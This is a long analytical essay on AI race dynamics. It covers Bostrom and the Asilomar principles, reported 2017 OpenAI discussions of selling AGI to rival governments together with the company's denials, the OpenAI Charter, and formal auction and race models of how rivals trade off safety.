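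He supported some kinds of openness. He thought developers should share safety techniques, and that openness about their goals would build trust. Openness about what their systems could do was harder to judge, because it would help governments prepare and show them when to take over a leading project, but might also make the race worse.

Sharing could calm a race if developers were confident that they would benefit even after losing, because they would have less reason to cut corners and could cooperate more easily. But a laboratory can publish everything in the early years and then stop when its work becomes valuable. Bostrom pointed out that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI. OpenAI's founders had already discussed such a change in private. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open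 as they came closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the results, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk agreed.

This means that rival governments would have had to trust OpenAI's later decisions. It doesn't prove that the founders were insincere about sharing the benefits, and Bostrom's own argument supports keeping some late-stage research secret. He suggested ways to make such trust easier, including shares in one another's companies, joint research and pledges to collaborate. He also suggested that a neutral third party might monitor progress at different organisations and help settle disputes. He gave this monitor no power over sales, and the paper does not discuss a developer that sells outside an arrangement.

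### The Asilomar principles and a CERN for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Its participants produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. One, on race avoidance, was that teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety. Two others were that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that its economic gains should reach all of humanity. The last of the 23 was close to Bostrom's common good principle, with the addition that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

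A developer that sold superintelligence exclusively to one government would clearly violate the spirit of that last principle. However, the signatories created no body to judge violations and no penalty for them. Anyone could sign, and signing did not commit anyone to joint decisions. The principles do not mention sales to rival states, and the one that explicitly opposes an arms race covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The conference did show that researchers from competing organisations could agree on broad aims, at a time when agreeing required them to give up little.

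Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made a more concrete proposal in July 2017. Writing in The New York Times, he called for an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where governments jointly fund thousands of scientists. He thought AI research had stalled because university laboratories were too small and companies had other priorities. An international laboratory could concentrate on a hard problem, such as teaching machines to read, and make its results available to the world.

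Marcus wanted to pool research, money and results. He left the membership open and did not ask anyone outside the laboratory to stop their own work, whereas the 1946 nuclear plan would have made national projects illegal. Members could not profit much from selling results that were already public, but they could use them to build private systems and sell those, which Marcus did not address. Bostrom had considered CERN as a precedent and concluded that an open scientific collaboration would not be suitable for superintelligence. He was worried about systems that might give their owners control of the world, while Marcus was trying to speed up AI that was still poor at reading.

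### The price of hardware

Marcus also observed that OpenAI, with about 50 employees, was tiny compared with CERN. By then OpenAI's leaders had reached a similar conclusion about their resources. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computing cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100, because researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment. In July he estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails OpenAI published. OpenAI had about 600 graphics processors and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible.

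These costs weakened the argument for wide distribution. Bostrom had noted that computing power matters more when everyone has the same algorithms, and that it is easier to buy and easier for governments to control. A country without enough chips could download the best code and still be unable to use it. Whoever controlled the hardware could charge for access even if all the research were free.

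The costs also gave OpenAI a reason to look for much richer backers. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another of the founders, replied the same day with a three-stage path. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year. In 2018 it would become a company that did research and made hardware. Later, at a date he marked with question marks, it would become a "Government project".

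## 2017 at OpenAI: a coalition proposal and a plan to make governments compete

In the autumn of 2017 an adviser presented OpenAI's leaders with a plan for international coordination on advanced AI, and the discussion turned to ways of getting money from governments. A former employee told the story second-hand in June 2024, and in 2026 The Wall Street Journal, The New Yorker and The Atlantic each published a fuller account. All three report that executives discussed selling AGI to rival powers, but they differ on who suggested it, how long the idea lasted and why the company dropped it. OpenAI rejects The New Yorker's account.

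### A laboratory in search of money

By July 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought the hardware for AGI might cost billions of dollars, according to emails OpenAI later published. They ran a nonprofit with about 60 employees and one main backer, Elon Musk. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's important contributions. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the staff then lost their jobs. Musk left early in 2018.

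Governments were one possible source of money. Brockman had written in July that OpenAI might eventually become a "Government project", which could describe a national programme at least as well as a sale abroad.

Altman was also asking Washington for help, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. That summer he allegedly told US intelligence officials that the Chinese had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that his company would need billions from the government to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He reportedly repeated the claim in several later meetings. After one of those meetings, he reportedly told an official that he would send evidence, but he never did.

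*OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World*, by Landymore, reports from the same article that an official who looked into the matter concluded Altman was using the claim as a "sales pitch". Altman replied that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. China did have a public plan to lead the world in AI, which Musk had pointed out to his colleagues in July, but a crash programme to build AGI would have been quite different. If the allegation is accurate, Altman was trying to raise money from one government by making it fear another, which required a rival that officials would find believable but not a second bidder.

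### Hedley's proposal

Hagey and Jin write that Amodei, who had joined OpenAI in 2016 and now runs its competitor Anthropic, hired an ethics and policy adviser in the autumn of 2017. They don't name the adviser, but the job and the presentation match those of Page Hedley, whom The New Yorker names. The adviser proposed that OpenAI first coordinate the other AI companies and then coordinate between those companies and the US government, which would lead to "something like an international coordination regime for advanced AI". PC Gamer describes Hedley's presentation more broadly, as a set of ways to avoid a global arms race, while Landymore mentions an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety.

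Hedley's plan would have started with laboratories, whereas the 1946 nuclear plan started with governments, which were to hand over their mines and plants. Starting with laboratories made sense in 2017, when few governments took AGI seriously and the laboratories at least knew what they were trying to build. A small group of companies could agree on some rules, much as seven nuclear exporters had done in the 1970s, and bring in governments once the rules were in place.

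OpenAI's central role would also have been awkward, because it would have been competing with the companies it coordinated. Bostrom had suggested a neutral third party for a similar job. If the US government had been the first to take part, China would have had reason to see the arrangement as American. In 1946, the Soviet Union had refused to rely on an international body in which it expected to be in the minority. But Hedley's proposal was a presentation to one company's leadership, and it could hardly have settled such questions at that stage.

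### The "countries plan"

According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw the beginnings of a fundraising idea in the presentation, which was that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council, so that the sale would not destabilise the world order. He presumably meant the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France).

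The New Yorker gives a harsher account, describing a scheme for OpenAI to enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, "perhaps by starting a bidding war among them" (quoted in PC Gamer). Ronan Farrow, who wrote the article with Andrew Marantz, told WNYC Studios that people at the top of the company had considered selling AGI to "the highest international bidder". Staff called the idea the "countries plan".

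If OpenAI sold to all five nuclear powers, none would gain an advantage over the others, and each would pay for fear of being the only one without the technology. An exclusive sale to the highest bidder would instead put the other four in danger. Jack Clark, whom The New Yorker identifies as OpenAI's policy director at the time, described something closer to a sale to all five. He said that Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma "where all of the nations need to give us funding", and that this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". On that description, every government would pay OpenAI, and none would end up safer from the others than before.

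Hedley remembers being aghast, and says the executives did not dispute that they were discussing perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented and asking "what if we sold it to Putin?" Hedley paraphrased Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" It is unclear what "worked" refers to, since the United States never auctioned the bomb, and when exporters competed to sell reactors in the 1970s, their governments became alarmed enough to form a suppliers' group.

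The Atlantic gives a different account of the plan's origin. 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, a Chinese-language summary of its article, attributes the plan to both Brockman and Sutskever. According to the summary, they first imagined an international alliance that would share AGI's benefits and manage its risks. This became a scheme in which the United States, China, Russia and other governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. The two men reportedly reasoned that leaders such as Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might one day force OpenAI to hand over its technology, so the company, which needed money, might as well profit first. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), also citing The Atlantic, reports that OpenAI considered a plan for American, Chinese and Russian access to its future AGI.

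Even if the premise is right, that reasoning has a weakness, because the money would have paid for faster work and the foreign governments might have received the technology sooner than they could have seized it. An early sale would also have left less time to agree on conditions for the technology's use.

PC Gamer's summary of The New Yorker's account presents the bidding idea as the opposite of the coalition proposal. In The Wall Street Journal's account, Brockman derived it from the proposal, and in the summary of The Atlantic's account, it was a later stage of the same plan. In all three, its purpose was to raise money. The objection that bidding would defeat a coalition is an inference from the episode, and the reports do not attribute it to Brockman. Whether the plan could have worked depends on conditions that only a formal model makes clear.

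### How the plan ended

Hedley hoped the idea would disappear, as outlandish brainstorming suggestions usually do. Instead, according to the passage thezvi quotes, executives seemed to become more excited about it, and they discussed it with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher who heard the details at a company meeting recalled thinking, "This is completely fucking insane."

According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei considered resigning because selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China seemed to him tantamount to treason. 聯合新聞網's summary of The Atlantic's reporting says he warned of a worse arms race, human rights abuses and damage to OpenAI's moral standing. Several other employees also talked about quitting, and The New Yorker reports that the company then abandoned the plan. Hedley thinks Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the risk of causing a war between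 great powers. That is an opponent's reading of Altman's motives, but losing staff was a serious threat to a laboratory of about 60 people that competed with Google for researchers.

It is uncertain how long OpenAI considered the plan. Hagey and Jin write that people "briefly batted around" the idea. The New Yorker dates its end to "later that month", directly after mentioning the donor, while Landymore, summarising the same article, writes that the plan ended "months later". Both could be right if executives approached the donor some time after Brockman first suggested the plan. 聯合新聞網's summary is harder to reconcile with these accounts because it says Microsoft's large investment, made in 2019, kept the plan from going ahead. Perhaps the company dropped the plan in 2017 or soon after, and Microsoft's money later removed the need for anything like it. If executives were still considering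 the idea in 2019, it lasted far longer than the other accounts suggest.

### The denials and the evidence

OpenAI called The New Yorker's characterisation "ridiculous". According to PC Gamer, the company said that nobody took such a plan seriously and that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks for cooperation between nations. Farrow said in the broadcast interview that the company had also described the plan as one of many ideas it considered for a time. Marantz added that one defence was that executives had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. Brockman says he was not serious, according to thezvi, who thinks the reporting shows otherwise.

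Parts of this defence are plausible. OpenAI had no AGI to sell, and people in a small laboratory can talk freely about a product that doesn't exist. The reports mention a conversation with a donor but no offer to a foreign government. Giving AGI to several powers would also have fit the founders' early promise to distribute AI widely, and would have resembled the shared access that some coalition proposals offer members.

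The claim about giving is hard to reconcile with Clark's recollection that the purpose was to get money from governments. The two might both be true if governments funded the research and then received the results for free, but in practice that would differ little from a sale. The denials also differ from each other. If Brockman was not serious, the discussion was idle talk, but the company's statement describes a discussion of international cooperation that people could well have meant sincerely.

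The New Yorker cites "several people involved" and "contemporaneous documents" for its claim that the plan was serious. Tech Brew says the wider investigation drew on hundreds of pages of previously undisclosed internal documents, including memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes. Documents from the time are better evidence than memories nearly nine years old. But the magazine's documents on the countries plan are unpublished, so readers cannot check whether they contain a detailed proposal, minutes of a meeting or one participant's complaints. Amodei's notes, if they cover the plan, would give only one participant's view.

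The most vivid details, including Clark's prisoner's dilemma, Hedley's quotations and the junior researcher's reaction, are recollections. Clark and Amodei now help run a competitor of OpenAI, and Brockman and Altman have reasons to play the episode down. The reporters may also have relied on some of the same people, so their three accounts may not be independent confirmations. Even so, a real discussion of selling AGI to rival powers probably took place and alarmed senior staff, though how far it had gone beyond discussion is much less certain.

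Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had told a version of the story before any of these articles appeared. Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war* covered his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reports that he had heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI's leaders once planned to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He dated the plan only to "several years ago". He was struck by the sales argument, in which the company would tell one government that if it did not act, China would.

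Aschenbrenner did not claim to have witnessed any of this, and OpenAI had fired him earlier that year. By his account, the company fired him after he wrote a memo warning that the Chinese Communist Party might steal its secrets, and its stated reason was that he had leaked information. OpenAI told Business Insider that it disagreed with his characterisation of its work, but the statement that Al-Sibai quotes does not address the bidding claim. His account shows that the story was circulating among people connected with OpenAI almost two years before The New Yorker published it. It adds little evidence for the plan, because his informants may have been the same people who later spoke to the reporters.

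### The Charter and its promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of its principles for pursuing AGI. Clark (2018) reproduced the text for a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but that it expected to need substantial resources.

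Selling AGI exclusively to one government would be hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise about concentrating power. Selling it to all five nuclear powers might be easier to defend on that ground, at least to those five. The Charter has no rule about selling to governments and no provision for making decisions jointly with them.

Its most unusual promise became known as the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

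The clause could slow a race, as Bostrom had hoped collaboration would, because if a leading project believed the promise, it would have one fewer competitor to fear. The text does not restrict the offer to companies, so a government project could also qualify.

But the promise applied only if OpenAI was behind, so the clause did not require it to slow down, share its work or admit anyone else to its decisions while it was ahead. OpenAI would also judge whether the other project was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. Two laboratories could both sign such a pledge and still race, each believing that the other was too careless to deserve help. No outsider could enforce the clause, and it would probably have needed a further agreement before it had any effect. It was a conditional promise by one developer, whereas pooled control would have required several parties to give up decisions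 at the same time.

The Charter may be connected to the dispute over the countries plan. It came out a few months later, and Amodei, who had opposed the plan, contributed more to the Charter than Brockman did, according to Hagey and Jin's account of Amodei's grievances. But Hagey and Jin do not say that the dispute led to the Charter, and its concerns about races and broad benefits go back to the company's founding. Without evidence from the drafting, the case for a connection rests only on the timing and Amodei's involvement.

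### What Clark asked Congress for

Clark testified on 18 April 2018, giving his title as strategy and communications director. He asked Congress to support ethical norms for AI research, the training of more researchers and the measurement of progress in AI. He suggested that the government pay for more doctoral students, run competitions for developers and perhaps revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science until 1995. He hoped that the United States would lead in AI and so be able to "coordinate the global response" to it, but he did not propose an international body.

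In testimony that bears on whether a coalition could control AI, Clark told Congress that "traditional control regimes" did not seem to apply, because AI was software, spread widely, ran on standard hardware and had developers all over the world. He said developers would need norms instead, and offered the Charter as an example of a public commitment that other companies might copy. Later proposals to control AI through specialised chips assume that the most capable systems need non-standard hardware.

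In his testimony, Clark asked for far less than Hedley had proposed the previous autumn, perhaps because the committee could fund students but could not negotiate a treaty. Nothing in the testimony connects it with the countries plan, and OpenAI did not propose international institutions until later.

### Microsoft's deal and the departures to Anthropic

In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's large backer, and the merge-and-assist clause became a source of conflict. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. The first was to preserve the clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

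Amodei confronted Altman, who reportedly denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. According to 聯合新聞網's summary of The Atlantic's account, Amodei also suspected that Altman had never really put Amodei's safety terms to Microsoft, despite telling him that Microsoft had refused them.

Even with a veto over mergers in place, OpenAI could have kept its Charter promise to stop competing and to assist, for example by lending researchers or computing power. But the veto would have let a commercial investor block a merger, the closest form of cooperation. If Amodei's account is right, the need for money led OpenAI directly to accept a term that weakened its own promise to cooperate.

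Amodei left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others, and members of the group founded Anthropic. The Atlantic counts the countries plan among his reasons, according to 聯合新聞網. It can't have been the decisive reason, because he stayed for about three years afterwards and in 2019 asked for and got a promotion to vice president of research. Hagey and Jin trace the break to concerns about safety and to quarrels over power and credit. Amodei resented the firings of 2017 and had stayed on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could remove him as chief executive. There were also fights over who would work on OpenAI's language models, and in 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him.

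When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo distinguishing companies that sell products, eventually including AGI, from "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's chief rivals, so a coalition of laboratories like the one Hedley had proposed would have needed to recruit another competitor.

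## Would bidding between states defeat a coalition? Two formal models

Whether the countries plan could have worked depends on how much frightened governments would pay and whether they could agree to pay nothing. Three economists studied nearly the same problem two decades earlier, using nuclear weapons as their example. They assumed that the item for sale was finished and reliable. In 2013, Bostrom and two colleagues published a model of a race with no seller, which they used to study how far competitors would neglect safety.

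### Ukraine's missiles and a seller who keeps the goods

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them, but both feared that Ukraine would sell weapons or bomb material to someone else. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and both countries rewarded it, though neither received a missile in return. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) lists $350 million in American economic aid in 1994, another $350 million for dismantling the weapons, and about $900 million in debts that Russia was thought to have cancelled. The paper studies how a seller in Ukraine's position could earn as much as possible.

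In the model, a seller has one indivisible item and several potential buyers. Each buyer places some value on owning the item and suffers a loss if another buyer gets it. The size of the loss depends on who gets it, since a state would fear a sale to a hostile neighbour more than one to a distant ally. If the seller keeps the item, nobody gains or loses anything.

The seller announces its rules in advance and can commit to following them. Each buyer then decides whether to take part. The seller cannot take money from a buyer that refuses, or force the item on it. Unlike in an ordinary auction, a government that refuses can still be worse off, because the item may go to its worst enemy. The seller therefore partly controls how much a government loses by refusing.

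The seller's most profitable rules exploit each government's fear of who else might get the item. If one government refuses to take part, the seller gives the item to whichever participant would harm that government most. If they all take part, the seller sells only if some government would gain at least as much from owning the item as the others would lose in total. Otherwise it keeps the item and charges every government for being spared the outcome it feared most.

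Let v be the value of the item to a possible owner, and let H be the loss a state would suffer under the owner it fears most. The most the seller can earn is

(the sum of H over all states) + max{0, the largest v minus the harm that this owner would do to the others}.

Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other voluntary procedure earns the seller more, except for the tiny amounts given up to make taking part strictly better than refusing. Under these rules, taking part is each government's best choice whatever the others do. The item ends up where it does the most good or the least harm overall, though the governments pay heavily for this.

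### An illustration with three states

Suppose, for illustration, that states A, B and C each value owning a system at 10 and lose 30 if a rival owns it. If A expects B to get the system unless A buys it, A will pay up to 40, which is the 10 it gains plus the 30 it avoids losing. So a sale brings the seller at most 40. The seller can't charge the other two states anything, because a rival already owns the system.

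The seller earns more by keeping the system than by selling it. It tells each state that a rival will get the system unless the state pays, and each pays up to 30, for a total of 90. A sale would bring only 40. The formula also gives 90. The three fears add up to 90, and the second term is zero because a sale would create 10 of value and 60 of harm. Each state has paid 30 only to keep the system from its rivals. Each additional state widens the gap, because it adds another 30 in fees while a sale still brings 40.

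Real governments would not know one another's valuations, a case Jehiel and colleagues also study. In one of their examples there are two buyers, and both the value of the item and the harm its owner would do vary randomly between 0 and 1. Under the best rules for the seller, each buyer pays at least 3/8, even one that values the item too little to have any chance of getting it. The seller also refuses to sell to a buyer who values the item at less than 3/4. If owning the item harmed no one else, that threshold would be 1/2. Selling less often lets the seller charge more for withholding the item. But it no longer knows how much harm a particular buyer would do, so it may sell to one who will do more harm than the sale is worth.

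### A pact not to pay and not to buy

A, B and C would all be better off if they ignored the seller, since each would then lose nothing. Jehiel and colleagues find this boycott unstable under their rules, because a state that takes part while the others stay away gets the item for slightly less than it is worth. However, their boycott has no penalties for leaving, and its members cannot pay one another to stay in.

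Suppose the three states sign a pact with a penalty for breaking it. If A is sure that B and C will keep their word, it gains at most 10 by defecting, and only if the seller gives the system away. If A is sure that a rival will buy, it would pay up to 40. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that a rival will buy if A does not, p the price and F the penalty. Buying is worth 10 − p − F to A, and keeping the pact is worth −30q. A therefore keeps the pact when

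F + p ≥ 10 + 30q.

If the seller charges nothing, the penalty must be 10 for a state that fully trusts the others, 25 for one that thinks a rival is as likely as not to buy, and 40 for one that is certain a rival will buy. At that price, better assurance reduces the penalty the pact needs, but not below 10. At a price above 10, a state that fully trusts the others needs no penalty.

The seller can therefore tempt a confident state only with a price below 10. To earn more, it has to make the states doubt one another, and each extra ten percentage points of doubt adds 3 to the price A would accept. That explains the appeal of the sales argument Aschenbrenner described, which relied on fear of China.

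If all three states reliably refuse to buy, the seller also cannot charge them for not selling, because it has no buyer to threaten them with. If even one state, say C, stays out of the pact, the seller can charge A and B up to 30 each for not selling to C. The pact must therefore include every state whose ownership the members fear, for much the same reason that the nuclear exporters of the 1970s needed France.

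The seller might also pay C to leave. If C agreed to act as a willing buyer, the seller could collect up to 60 from A and B and pass most of it to C, so a penalty of 10 would not keep C in the pact. The other members could make a counteroffer. According to Jehiel and colleagues, if buyers can pay one another, they can find an agreement that leaves them better off under any procedure the seller chooses, unless one of them values the item enormously. But a seller who anticipates the agreement can design a procedure that gives some members a reason to break it. The side that can respond to the other's plan therefore seems to have the advantage.

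Timing matters too, because a penalty has to hurt the defector before it can use what it bought.

### How far the assumptions fit AI

The seller's income depends on governments believing its threat. Suppose A refuses to pay while B and C are willing. The seller could then earn 60 from B and C by keeping the system, but only 40 by carrying out its threat and selling to one of them. A might reasonably expect the seller not to sell, and if A refused without consequence, B and C would have less reason to pay. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's revenue depends on threats it may later prefer not to carry out.

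The promise not to sell has a similar weakness. After collecting 90 from the three states, the seller still has the system and could ask one of them for up to 40 more. Ukraine could make its promise convincing by dismantling its missiles. An AI developer could delete a model, but nobody could be sure it had kept no copy, and its staff would still know how to train another.

Jehiel and colleagues also assume that the seller has only one unit, whereas an AI company can give any number of customers access to the same model. Suppose the system is worth 10 only to a sole owner, and a state that shares it with a rival gains nothing, but avoids the loss of 30. If B and C buy access, A will pay up to 30 to avoid being left out. The seller can collect 90 by selling to all three, which is as much as it could earn by selling to nobody. Vesperoni (2014) reaches a related result in *War profiteering*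 for an arms dealer who can sell to both sides of a conflict. If weapons only change how the two sides divide a fixed amount of resources, the dealer always does best by selling to both.

Theft and independent discovery lower what a seller can charge. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that rivals may copy, steal or rediscover AI capabilities, so a lead may not last. If A thinks there is an even chance that a rival will get the system anyway, paying to prevent a sale saves it only 15 on average. The most the seller can collect by selling to nobody falls from 90 to 45. This does little to help the coalition, because its members still have reason to fear one another.

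The assumption that fits an AI company worst is that no buyer can coerce the seller. Ukraine was a sovereign state, but a company has a home government that can forbid exports, as the United States did when it barred Westinghouse from offering Brazil enrichment technology. Suppose A is the company's home state and bans foreign sales. Neither B nor C then has any reason to pay the company not to sell to the other, and neither can pay it to refuse A. The company can earn at most 10, the amount A would pay for the system, and it earns nothing if A seizes the system.

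A home government that held firm could therefore stop the kind of bidding reported at OpenAI without any international coalition. But B and C would be no safer, because A would control the system. A could use it or sell it, and A's threats would be more believable than a company's because no higher authority could stop A from carrying them out.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The shared-access version of the illustration is closest to the plan that Clark, quoted by PC Gamer, called a prisoner's dilemma. At a price below 10, A does better by buying whether or not its rivals buy. If all three buy, each has paid but none has an advantage. This version is a true prisoner's dilemma, and the seller earns less than 30 in total.

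At a price between 10 and 30, A would rather stay out if the others do, and buys only if it expects a rival to buy. This is an assurance game, and the seller can earn up to 90. A company trying to maximize revenue would choose the higher price, so Clark probably named the wrong game, although he was right about the result he feared. A coalition could defeat the seller with verification alone at the higher price, but would also need penalties at the lower one.

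People also describe AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to laboratories that see a need to slow down but cannot risk doing so alone. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, infer that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would keep going even if its rivals slowed down. If the two men meant what they said, their companies are in an assurance game instead, but they could have given the same answers without meaning them.

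### Racing to the precipice

In the race model, unlike the auction model, the first AI might cause a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build that AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

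A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

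s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. This is the model's Nash equilibrium.

If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins, and a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, which isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

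The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas imply when μ is 1. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In most cases, more teams mean more risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

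In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity always reduces the risk. They suggest that rivals could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams. But enmity between great powers might be high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

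Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Once teams know their own strength, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' as well depends on enmity and the importance of skill (μ). Openness is safer than secrecy when both are low, but secrecy is safer at maximum enmity if μ is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy could also destroy the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

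The formula for full information also suggests that a sale could make a race more dangerous, because the leader can be careful only while it is ahead. If a seller sold the runner-up enough capability to match the leader, Δ would fall to zero, and so would the leader's safety. In this model, selling to all the rivals at once, as Brockman reportedly suggested, would produce the most dangerous race possible. It might still prevent one state from dominating the others, a benefit the model does not include.

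In this very simple model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot pause, inspect its rivals or change course after seeing what they do. The model therefore provides little evidence about whether an agreement to hold back would last.

### Later models: what rivals can see

Researchers have since built several models to test whether more information really makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race for a dangerous military technology in which states trade safety against performance. When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, while close rivals have more reason to compete. In this model, a race is also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

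*Racing to Ruin* focuses on whether a firm knows that its rival has stopped, rather than how strong the rival is. In its model, two firms develop a technology, and a firm that stops can never start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while every advance risks a disaster that ruins both. A firm keeps going until the next step no longer raises its profits by a larger proportion than the added risk takes away. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows that its rival will respond by stopping too.

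This result can fail if detection is too slow. Both firms may then race until disaster is certain, because neither learns soon enough that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm would like the other to stop first and is now able to wait for proof.

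Treaty inspections would probably reveal both capabilities and conduct. If the 2013 model is right about capabilities, it might be best for inspectors to report whether members have kept the limits without telling them how close the race is.

### Later models: when restraint pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down, pause and resume AI development. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and continues even during a pause until the research catches up. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

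Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), restraint cannot last, because each firm does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down at least briefly. Between these thresholds, either racing or restraint can last. If g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

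In that middle range, both firms usually prefer restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down against a rival that never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the harm that each firm's progress does to the other.

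Two firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if either breaks it, provided that restraint is worth more to both than a race. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if cheating is discovered soon enough, because a longer delay gives the cheating firm a bigger lead before its rival responds. A pact among buyers would have the same problem if members could buy in secret.

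Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and would be more cautious if they also counted the harm to everyone else. But governments may care more than firms about their position relative to a rival, which corresponds to a higher β in the model.

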